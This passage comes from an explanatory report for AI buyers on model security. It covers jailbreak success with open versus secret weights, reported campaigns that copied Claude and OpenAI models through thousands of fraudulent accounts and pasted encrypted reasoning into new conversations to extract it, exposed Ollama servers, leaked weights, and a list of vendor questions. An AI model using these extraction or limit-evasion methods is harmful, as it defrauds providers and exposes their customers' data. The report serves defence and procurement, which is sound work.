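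Outside researchers have also learned much of what is known about weaknesses in language models, including closed ones, by studying open models. But Zingg and colleagues conclude that openness currently favours attackers in jailbreaking, because developers can't easily repair a model or withdraw a flawed version. Their conclusion mainly concerns harm to the public. A company that uses a model to summarise its own reports faces little risk if a stranger jailbreaks another copy, but one that screens hostile messages is more exposed because the sender can practise on the same weights.

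### Whether secret weights are a defence

In cryptography, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. A vendor that relies on secret weights is treating them as the key. Weights make a poor key because each answer the model gives reveals a little about them, and because replacing them after a leak means training another model, whereas a company can replace a leaked password in minutes.

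Secrecy makes some attacks harder. It roughly halved GCG's success in tests by Tan and colleagues, and it stops outsiders from removing safeguards by editing the model. It also forces attackers who want feedback from the real model to send queries, which a provider can count and block.

Other attacks hardly depend on access to the weights. Prompts in other languages succeeded 11 to 25 percent of the time in the same tests without any access to a model, and Zingg and colleagues cite several studies in which black-box jailbreaks often succeeded. The membership inference studies they cite found attacks only marginally stronger on open-weight models than on closed ones. For these attacks, a company gains more from careful training and limits on what the model can do than from hiding the weights. A vendor can measure how much the weights help attackers of its own product by giving them to one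 group of testers and giving another group only the customer's interface.

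## Reports and surveys of systems in use

Researchers choose their own targets and methods, so the experiments described so far show what an attacker could do but not how often attacks happen. Evidence of real attacks comes mainly from companies' reports about their own services, scans of the internet, and surveys of people who build AI systems. Most of the published cases involve copying models through cloud APIs, partly because providers can see those requests, while nobody can see an attacker testing a downloaded model on their own computer.

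### Copying campaigns reported by AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying the abilities of its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to make over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax made over 13 million of these, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000.

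Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It believes the companies copying Claude bought access from resellers, which spread requests over many accounts and replaced those that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

The requests focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against written criteria, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. This is a simple version of the reconstruction that Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov later tested in the laboratory.

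Anthropic published larger numbers in September. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) adds that Anthropic attributed over 12 million copying attempts in 14 days to DeepSeek.

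Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* says Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, a description too general to verify.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes a different kind of campaign, in which operators tried from early July to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. They copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and asked the model to write it out, much as Panfilov and colleagues did in their experiments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports that the number of suspicious users reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI said it had stopped the campaign.

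The table compares the campaigns for which the companies gave both a number of requests and a number of accounts.

| Reported by | Accused | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba | Over 151 million in three months | Over 3,500 | About 43,000 |
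| Anthropic, September | Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 5,380 | About 56 |
| OpenAI, September | People linked to Moonshot, for part of the activity | 16,000 in two days | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

The table contains only campaigns that the providers caught, so it probably underrepresents those that sent few requests from each account.

The reports don't measure how much the copiers gained. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI described the extraction attempts as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. The number of requests to Claude also doesn't show how much of a competitor's progress came from copied answers and how much from its own research.

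### How the companies identified the copiers

Attribution requires the provider to show that many accounts belong to one operation, and then to connect that operation to a company.

Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It then traced the accounts to particular researchers using request metadata, the technical information attached to each request. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic used metadata and infrastructure, and compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the MiniMax campaign, the operators redirected nearly half of their traffic to it within 24 hours.

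According to Exame, Anthropic treated the Alibaba activity as one operation because the accounts all used the same fixed prompt to extract reasoning. The shared prompt is good evidence that the accounts belonged together, but someone outside Alibaba could have written it, so connecting the accounts to the company requires other evidence.

OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the campaign to people working for Moonshot and said it wasn't sure that all the operators were connected. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and declined to provide more "for security reasons". OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

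Outsiders can check some of this. Panfilov and colleagues had independently shown that the method worked, but their experiments can't show who used it against OpenAI. Outsiders would need the account records, payment details and network addresses to determine that, and the providers keep these private. Publishing them could expose customers' data and help copiers avoid detection, but keeping them private leaves the public relying on companies that compete with the accused.

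Anthropic says it shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities, and that some of them had seen the same operators on their own services. This is stronger evidence than one company's account. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access US models, and Just Security treats this as corroboration of Anthropic's account. But OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, and companies that share indicators may repeat each other's conclusions.

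### The US government's accusations

In April 2026, the White House accused China of an industrial-scale copying campaign. In a memo quoted by ASIS International, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, described tens of thousands of proxy accounts and the use of jailbreaks to expose proprietary information.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies concluded from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' development work.

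The advisory's entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the US models the companies allegedly copied and the skills they wanted, but not the account records or traffic that would support the claims. Some entries also conflict with the models' public release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a dozen models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. All the Claude models on that list came out after DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September 2025, after the stated period.

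DeepSeek later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those and given the wrong dates. Another problem is that the Moonshot list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. These errors suggest that nobody checked the details carefully, but they don't refute the main accusation.

The agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own reports. If so, their agreement with Anthropic and OpenAI is weaker evidence than it seems.

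### Replies from China and the accused

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a common and neutral technique. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the allegations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

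The US agencies also acknowledge that distillation has legitimate uses. The dispute is over fraudulent accounts, evasion of regional restrictions and breaches of the providers' terms, none of which the argument about neutrality covers.

Moonshot denied in July that distillation had produced its Kimi K3 model. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial came before OpenAI's accusation in September and concerned only how K3 was made. People connected with the company could have collected reasoning traces in July without using them in that model.

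Companies outside China have also trained on competitors' outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. An admission in court is stronger evidence than a rival's unpublished logs. Tom's Hardware cites a claim that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

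### Effects on other customers

According to Exame, Anthropic found that, as part of the alleged copying, Moonshot forwarded some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did something similar. The forwarded requests included sensitive information from individuals and large multinationals. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Moonshot had told its customers about the forwarding.

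If this is correct, those customers' data reached a provider they hadn't chosen, through accounts the provider considered fraudulent. A buyer who examines only the named vendor's security would miss this risk.

People copying a model can also buy logs of conversations that others had with it. Tom's Hardware points out that this is hard to stop because the original users were legitimate customers. A provider's limit on requests wouldn't affect the buyers.

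Defences against model copying could affect honest customers too. An advisory from CISA and other agencies suggests that providers alter their answers to suspected copiers or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. Its warning signs include use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). A company that automates document processing could easily produce both.

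A business flagged by mistake could receive worse answers without knowing why. Blocking its account would at least give it a decision to appeal.

### Model servers open to the internet

A company that runs a model itself can avoid these provider policies, but it has to secure the server. Two scans looked for publicly reachable servers running Ollama, the open-source program described earlier.

Researchers at Cisco searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for signs of Ollama, such as the network port it normally uses. In September 2025, they reported 1,139 exposed servers. They sent a harmless question to test whether strangers could use the servers, and models on 214 of them responded.

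In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scanning. About 23,000 of these hosts accounted for most of the activity, and nearly half of the total advertised the ability to call software tools.

The totals differ largely because Cisco sampled one search engine at one time, while the second team added up everything that appeared over nearly ten months. The larger figure includes machines that were online only briefly, and it may count a machine more than once if its internet address changed. Many of the owners were probably hobbyists, so neither scan measures what share of companies leave their models exposed.

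By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. Most of the exposed servers therefore probably became reachable because someone changed a setting, or ran the program in a container that opened it to the network, without adding a password. A stranger who finds such a server can send it unlimited queries at the owner's expense. Ollama's interface also has commands for deleting models and uploading them to another registry, so the stranger might be able to take a privately fine-tuned model. If an application on the server lets the model use tools, the stranger may be able to reach those too.

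### Licensed weights that leaked

Vendors sometimes give selected customers readable weights under contract. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and people who tried it suspected it came from Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. He described it as a compressed and watermarked version of an older model, which Mistral had built from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with customers quickly.

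In one leak, a customer already had a usable model file, so nobody had to break encryption or read a server's memory. A watermark may help a vendor find the source of such a leak, but it doesn't prevent copying. Similarly, in 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone shared them publicly about a week after the announcement.

A sealed product would have prevented an employee from simply uploading the weights. These two cases show that whether a vendor's weights stay secret can depend on the least careful person at any customer with access. They can't be used to estimate how often leaks happen, because a customer who copies weights and keeps quiet would leave no public record.

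### What practitioners said about access in 2023

The reports above don't describe the systems of most organisations, which aren't AI laboratories. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. It compares their answers about what third parties could reach with the access that published attacks require.

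| What third parties could access | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Could send queries and see outputs | 32.8% |
| No access to training data, queries, weights or outputs | 25.1% |
| Could send queries but not see outputs | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| Incomplete answers | 25.1% |

The remaining participants reported less common combinations. In the answers about weights alone, 7.7 percent said their models were publicly available and 75.5 percent said they gave third parties no access to theirs.

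The combined answers show that white-box evasion was possible for 4.1 percent of participants and black-box evasion for 34.6 percent. For about 10 percent, outsiders could see outputs but couldn't choose the inputs, a situation that model extraction researchers have rarely studied.

The low figure for white-box attacks may understate attackers' access, because the survey counted only access to the participant's own model, and 48.1 percent of participants said they fine-tuned models from third parties. If the original model was public, an attacker could have downloaded it and prepared attacks on that copy, as Tan and colleagues later did with language models.

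### Query budgets

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a third party could submit, and compared the answers with two reviews of published attacks.

| Queries | Participants who allowed this many | Black-box evasion papers that needed this many | Model extraction papers that needed this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
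| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

The team concluded that researchers concentrate on query budgets that companies rarely allow. The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8 percent of participants set their limit in that range.

That comparison makes the attacks look less practical than they are. An attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system that allows 50,000 or has no limit. Adding up the rows shows that about 29 percent of participants allowed at least 100 queries, and about 17 percent allowed more than 100,000. Among those who allowed any queries and gave a figure, roughly two-thirds allowed at least 100. Grosse and colleagues make a similar calculation in their discussion, but they emphasise the mismatch in their headline finding.

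A query limit also restricts an attacker less if it applies to each account separately. With the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported, an attacker could send 2.4 million queries to a service that allowed only 100 per account. The survey can't show how many participants would have noticed this.

### Limits of the survey

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants between April and July 2023 through personal contacts, social media, LinkedIn messages and online communities for machine-learning practitioners. Participants weren't paid, and many took part because the subject interested them. About 77 percent of their companies were headquartered in North America or Europe. The sample wasn't random, although ages, degrees and company sizes resembled those in earlier surveys of AI workers.

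The team excluded people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. This made sense for a survey about building models, but many companies have since adopted hosted language models without building their own. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to the average company in late 2026. Only 51.7 percent of participants had models in production, so some of the others may have described plans rather than working systems.

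The questionnaire grouped clients with employees as having access within a company, and treated access for third parties or for anyone at all separately. A company whose paying customers could query its model might therefore have answered that third parties had no access. The 25.1 percent reporting no third-party access could include systems that leave a buyer exposed to the vendor's other customers.

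The survey also combined labels, confidence scores and other outputs in one category, so participants in the 32.8 percent group could face very different risks. Finally, people reported what they believed about their systems, and an engineer may not know that an old test server still accepts queries.

### Design changes instead of robust training

A company worried about evasion can try to train a robust model, which an attacker can't easily fool with altered inputs. This usually means creating such inputs during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies would do better to change the system around the model. Robust training can take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

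The authors sorted attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. They considered black-box and grey-box evasion realistic, and thought companies could largely address model theft and leaks of training data by other means. They judged white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to cause harm. For example, an attacker who could secretly alter a medical scan to change a diagnosis could probably alter the patient's record instead.

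These ratings are the authors' judgement, and later evidence supports some better than others. The point about medical records makes sense for an attacker who has to break in, but not for one who can download the weights or buy a device that contains them. Raff and colleagues accept this exception for products installed on users' machines, and consider robust training one of the few workable defences against the Cylance bypass.

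Raff and colleagues' argument about theft has held up less well. They doubted that a competitor would steal a model it could build itself. They discussed an experiment in which researchers copied a translation service for a single pair of languages, and calculated that copying a service with over 100 languages would take more than 5,000 such attacks, which would hardly be easier than building one. But a general language model offers many skills through one interface, and if the 2026 accusations are even partly correct, several competitors found copying worthwhile.

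Raff and colleagues propose several ways to make evasion harder or less useful, but other published evidence suggests that each has a limit.

| Design change | How it helps | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Require payment details or an access key | Makes repeated queries more expensive and easier to trace | Copiers obtained thousands of fraudulent accounts |
| Retrain the model regularly | An attack prepared on the old version may fail | Attacks prepared on a public model can still work on its fine-tuned versions |
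| Add rules written by people | The attacker has to get past the rules as well as the model | The Cylance bypass exploited a component that overruled the main model |
| Check a random sample of decisions carefully | Gives the company an estimate of how often attacks happen | Finds an attack only after the model has made its decision |

They also recommend looking at who is using a service and why. For example, if a customer who appears to live in France queries a translation service in many language pairs but never in French, the company might ask what the customer is doing.

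### The break-even calculation

Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of mistakes with and without robust training to show when it is worth the loss of accuracy. In their comparison, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and A is the ordinary model's accuracy on normal inputs. Robust training lowers that accuracy by z. An ordinary mistake costs c_n, and a mistake caused by an attack costs c_a.

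The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model. The robust model makes mistakes on attacks only as often as it does on normal inputs, at a rate of 1 − A + z. The expected costs per input are then

ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling the ordinary mistakes that both models make leaves

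c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

The left side is the benefit of stopping attacks, and the right side is the cost of the extra ordinary mistakes. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy that is worth accepting:

z = c_a pA / [c_n(1 − p) + c_a p].

Suppose the ordinary model is 95 percent accurate, 1 percent of inputs are attacks and all mistakes cost the same. Then z = 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate. In 10,000 inputs, the ordinary model makes 495 mistakes on the 9,900 normal ones and fails on all 100 attacks, for a total of 595. A robust model that is 94.05 percent accurate on everything also makes 595.

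Mistakes caused by attacks often cost more than other mistakes. A borrower approved in error may still repay the loan, but a fraudster who has moved the money abroad won't. If mistakes caused by attacks cost ten times as much, the acceptable loss rises from 0.95 to about 8.7 percentage points.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Equal costs | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
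|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 points | 0.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.1% | 0.1 points | 0.9 points | 8.6 points |
| 1% | 0.95 points | 8.7 points | 47.7 points |

The recommendation against robust training therefore depends heavily on two numbers that few companies know. An internal tool that strangers never use may belong in the top row, but a fraud detector or an email filter could belong in the bottom row, where the same formula would favour robust training even if it reduced accuracy considerably.

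### Testing the assumptions

The model is generous to robust training in one respect. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that robust models are resistant and not immune, and that attacks on ordinary models don't always work. If a share s of attacks fools the ordinary model and a share r fools the robust one, the break-even condition becomes

c_a p(s − r) = c_n(1 − p)z.

With s = 0.9, r = 0.5 and an attack rate of 1 percent, the acceptable loss at equal costs falls to 0.4 points. If attacks cost ten times as much, it falls from 8.7 points to 4.

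The calculation also leaves out the extra cost of training. When all mistakes cost the same amount c, the robust model saves c(pA − z) per input. If c is $1, the attack rate is 1 percent and the robust model loses half a percentage point of accuracy, it saves $0.0045 per input. A company that spent an extra $100,000 on training would then need about 22 million inputs to recover the money. If it retrained every quarter, it would have to recover the cost each quarter.

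A fixed attack rate is less realistic because attackers repeat what works. A filter that faces few attacks today could face many after someone publishes a method, so a company that estimates the attack rate p from a quiet year may underestimate the benefit of robust training. Random checks help keep the estimate current. If a company carefully checks 3,000 inputs chosen at random from a given period and finds no attacks, it can be about 95 percent confident that the rate in that period was below 0.1 percent.

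Average harm can also hide a rare disaster. A bank can absorb many small losses from fraud, but a hospital may not accept even one attack that changes a patient's treatment. Ordinary mistakes, such as blocking a legitimate email and delivering a malicious one, also differ in the harm they cause.

In the formula, design changes mainly lower p, the share of inputs that are attacks. Suppose a company can reduce that share from 1 percent to 0.1 percent by restricting access, and each successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake. The accuracy worth giving up for robust training then falls from 8.7 percentage points to 0.9. The company should still subtract the cost of the restriction, including the loss of any honest customers it drives away.

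## Questions to put to vendors, and what a good answer contains

Buyers can take many useful questions from the AI security guidance published by governments and industry bodies. That guidance covers protecting weights and data more fully than it covers what a model's outputs and response times reveal, so buyers have to add some questions about those.

### What official guidance covers

DSIT (2025), the UK government's technology department, published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. It planned to submit the code to ETSI, a European standards body, as the basis for a global standard, and then update the code to match. ETSI adopted the current version of that standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026), the UK update was still pending in mid-January. A buyer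 who wants a fixed text in a contract should therefore cite the ETSI standard by its version number, 2.1.1.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) has 13 principles, from design to disposal. None mentions outputs, side signals or weights in its title, but several are broad enough to include them, such as those on protecting assets, securing infrastructure, testing, and monitoring behaviour. If a vendor claims to meet the standard, the buyer can ask how it applied these principles to its interface. A companion document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess conformity, so the buyer can also ask for the results of an assessment.

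The NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with US and allied partners, recommends that organisations deploying AI require a threat model from the developer. A threat model describes who might attack the system and how. The guidance also recommends that APIs return only the data a task needs, and that the organisation isolate the weights, encrypt them, and require two people to approve access.

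The agencies wrote this guidance for organisations that run another developer's AI system on their own premises or in a private cloud. It excludes organisations that use a system someone else operates, such as cloud API customers. It mentions side channels only in connection with the hardware that stores weights, and doesn't cover packet sizes or shared caches, which can expose a customer's prompts.

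The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, publishes a longer catalogue called the AI Controls Matrix. According to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), it now contains 247 controls, 13 of them on model security, and comes with a 320-question questionnaire. That questionnaire, the Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), asks vendors whether they meet each control and leaves space for evidence. One question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A vendor could truthfully answer yes and still return detailed scores to every customer.

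A completed questionnaire is a self-assessment. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) describes how a vendor can submit one to a registry to obtain "STAR for AI Level 1". Level 2 requires a third-party audit, so a buyer should ask which level a vendor holds.

The instructions for those auditors, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), address the relevant attacks more directly. Auditors are to check whether a provider tests for evasion and extraction, protects its API against model theft, and signs its model files. For models with published weights, the suggested checks include measures such as weight obfuscation. A buyer should give that measure little credit, because disguising a file does nothing once anyone can download the original.

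The advice to buyers is less detailed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) marks 10 of the 13 model-security controls "Not Applicable" to customers. It explains, for example, that customers can't make a model more robust because they neither train it nor have access to it. This is true for customers who use a cloud API, but a company that fine-tunes open weights does much of a model provider's work, so it should use the provider guidelines as well.

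| Guidance | Outputs | Side signals | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard | General principles on testing and monitoring | No separate principle | General principle on protecting assets |
| NSA and partners | Return the minimum; log outputs | Only for hardware that stores weights | Isolation, encryption and restricted access |
| CSA controls and audit guide | Log outputs and scores; test for extraction | Not in the 13 model-security controls | Checksums, signatures and monitoring of encryption |
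| CSA customer guide | Log and review outputs | Not in the 13 model-security controls | Ask the vendor for evidence of integrity |

Other schemes can add evidence. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, lists evasion, model extraction and model inversion among the topics in its AI certification. But a buyer should check which attack each measure addresses. For example, a RAND table of controls combines encrypting weights with differential privacy and lists six kinds of attack that the combination addresses, including model theft and manipulated inputs. Encrypting weights doesn't stop manipulated inputs, though, and differential privacy doesn't protect parameters.

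### Outputs, limits and logs

The 15 questions below fill these gaps. A good answer applies to the exact version and settings the buyer will use and includes evidence the buyer can check.

Scores make most attacks easier, so the vendor should list every field that its interface returns, including those outside the main answer, and who receives it. Proofpoint's scores were in email headers, and a fine-tuning service may report training losses even when the ordinary API returns no scores. The vendor should also list the settings a user can change, because settings that look harmless can reveal information when combined, as logit bias and log-probabilities did.

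An attacker can get around a query limit by opening many accounts, so a vendor that sets one also needs alerts for suspicious patterns and a way to link accounts. The NSA guidance suggests watching for frequent or repetitive inputs.

Detection requires logs, which can contain the buyer's confidential prompts. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that output logs include confidence scores. The scores help an investigator work out what an attacker learned, but anyone who steals the logs gets them too. The buyer should also ask what happens to customers the vendor wrongly suspects of copying, since US agencies have suggested that providers secretly give suspected copiers worse answers.

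| Question | Evidence to request | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which outputs and scores does each type of user receive? | Complete sample responses, including headers, errors and fine-tuning reports | "Only the answer", with no sample |
| 2. Which settings can users change, and in what combinations? | A list of settings for the exact version, and a test account | "All the standard options" |
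| 3. How many queries can one person send through all their accounts? | The limits, the method for linking accounts, and the result of a test | A limit for each key, with no limit on keys |
| 4. What does the vendor log, for how long, and who can read it? | A sample record, a deletion schedule and an example alert | "Everything, for security reasons" |
| 5. What happens to an account under suspicion? | Terms that provide notice and an appeal | The vendor may alter answers without telling the customer |

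### Caches and traffic

A vendor may answer questions about other customers by pointing to its encryption, but encryption doesn't prevent the traffic and cache leaks described earlier.

The buyer can test for a shared cache by repeating the timing test that Gu and colleagues used, with accounts in two organisations. It can check for leaks in traffic by recording the packets while the service streams a known answer and comparing their sizes with the lengths of the words.

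These tests should use the route that employees will use, including any gateway or chatbot software that might undo the provider's protections.

| Question | Evidence to request | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Which customers, departments or users share a prompt cache? | Cache settings and permission for a test with two accounts | "Customer data is encrypted" |
| 7. How does the service hide the length and timing of streamed text? | A description of padding and batching, and a packet recording | "We use TLS" |

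### Weights, base models and libraries

The buyer needs to know where the weights are decrypted and who controls that machine, because "encrypted at rest" describes only how they are stored. Theft of the weights also puts the buyer at risk, since a criminal can use them to practise attacks on the buyer's system. If the vendor relies on trusted hardware, it should name the hardware and say whether its protection covers physical attacks. The NSA guidance recommends storing encryption keys separately from the encrypted model, in a hardware security module, a device built to protect keys.

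The buyer should also ask which public model the vendor started from. The buyer can then look up that model's known weaknesses and test whether attacks prepared on it also work on the product. A vendor that considers the name confidential could disclose it under a non-disclosure agreement or let an independent tester run the attacks.

The same applies to the software around the model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) recommends recording where data, models and other components came from, known as provenance tracking. If the vendor supplies a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product, a buyer that reads about a flaw in a serving program can quickly check whether the product uses that program instead of waiting for the vendor to say.

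| Question | Evidence to request | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Where are the weights stored and decrypted, and who can reach them? | A diagram of the machines, a list of roles, and attestation records if the vendor uses trusted hardware | "The file is encrypted" |
| 9. Which public model, if any, is the product based on? | The model's name and version, and tests of attacks prepared on it | "It's proprietary" |
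| 10. Which libraries and file formats does the product use? | A bill of materials, file hashes and signatures | The model needs unreviewed code from the internet to load |

### Other customers, fine-tuning and changes

A "dedicated instance" usually means that each customer gets separate computing resources, but the model running on them can still be identical to everyone else's. An attacker who finds a way past one copy could then use the same method against every customer, as with Cylance. The vendor should specify whether the weights, rules and thresholds differ between customers.

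If the vendor offers fine-tuning, the buyer should ask who can change the model and whether other people can query a model trained on the buyer's examples. The vendor should repeat its safety tests on the fine-tuned version.

Buyers also need notice of changes to the model, filters and interface. The NSA guidance recommends a full evaluation of accuracy, performance and security before an organisation deploys a new version. A cloud customer can't do that evaluation if the provider replaces the model without warning. Under a reasonable arrangement, the provider gives notice before ordinary updates but can make emergency fixes immediately and explain them afterwards.

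| Question | Evidence to request | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| 11. Do other customers receive the same weights, rules or thresholds? | A list of the parts that differ | "Every customer has a separate instance" |
| 12. Who can fine-tune the model, and who can use the result? | Access roles, data terms, and safety tests of a fine-tuned version | "We tested the original model" |
| 13. How does the vendor announce changes, and can the buyer go back? | Last year's change log, the notice period and the procedure for returning to an earlier version | "We improve the model continuously" |

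### Tests and repairs

A vendor's claim that its product "passed red-teaming" (testing by simulated attack) is hard to interpret without knowing what access the testers had. Testers who saw only the model's predicted labels may have missed an attack that uses its confidence scores. The vendor's report should specify the attacks the testers tried, their access, the number of queries, the success rate, and whether they adapted their methods to the defences.

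If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, an attacker who can make 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes. The estimate covers only the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

The buyer should then ask what the vendor does when an attack works. As Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, a summary of an expert workshop, developers who can't fully correct a flaw may leave the model online and try to limit the harm. That can be sensible, but the buyer needs to know about it.

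| Question | Evidence to request | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14. Which attacks did testers try, with what access and how many queries? | The full report, including failures and the version tested | "An independent firm approved it" |
| 15. What does the vendor do after a successful attack or a leak of weights? | A timeline of a past incident and the temporary measures used | "We would issue a patch" |

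### Priorities for each deployment

A buyer with limited time should start with the questions that its deployment makes most important.

| Deployment | Ask first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary model behind a cloud API | 1, 3, 6, 13 | Strangers can query the same model, and the vendor can change it |
| Proprietary model in a private cloud account | 4, 8, 11, 13 | The buyer depends on the cloud host and may share a model with other customers |
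| Sealed on-premise product | 8, 11, 14, 15 | Other customers can study a copy without supervision |
| On-device model | 1, 8, 11, 14 | Users can query it offline and may be able to extract it |
| Open-weight model behind a host's API | 6, 9, 10, 13 | The weights are public, and the host controls the software and version |
| Open-weight model on the buyer's machines | 9, 10, 12, 14 | The buyer is responsible for the model's source, changes and tests |

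An organisation that runs open-source code on its own machines has no vendor to answer most of these questions. The developers of the model and the serving software can explain their designs, but they don't know how the organisation has configured its system. The organisation's staff have to answer questions 1 to 8 and 10 to 15, and can ask the original developer only about the base model and its tests.

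The organisation should make someone responsible for each answer. The security team can check whether strangers can reach the server and whether departments share a cache. The team that manages the model can record the file's hash, the library versions and each round of fine-tuning. Someone also has to follow security announcements for the serving software. The NSA guidance also recommends inspecting an imported model in a separate development area before running it on the main network.

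A deployment that runs private weights on open-source serving code needs the same checks, but question 8 matters more because the organisation needs to keep the weights secret. A company that runs published weights unchanged can spend less on hiding the file and more on preventing someone from replacing it.

### An insurer choosing a fraud model

Suppose an insurer handles 200,000 claims a year and wants a model to score each one for fraud. It will send the 20,000 highest-scoring claims to investigators and pay the rest. It can use a cloud API, buy a sealed on-premise product, or fine-tune an open-weight model on its past claims.

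The likely attacker is a group that files false claims. With all three options, an ordinary claimant sees only whether the insurer pays, asks questions or refuses. This signal is slow and unreliable, since an investigator may contact a claimant for reasons unrelated to the score. The options differ mainly in where the group can practise.

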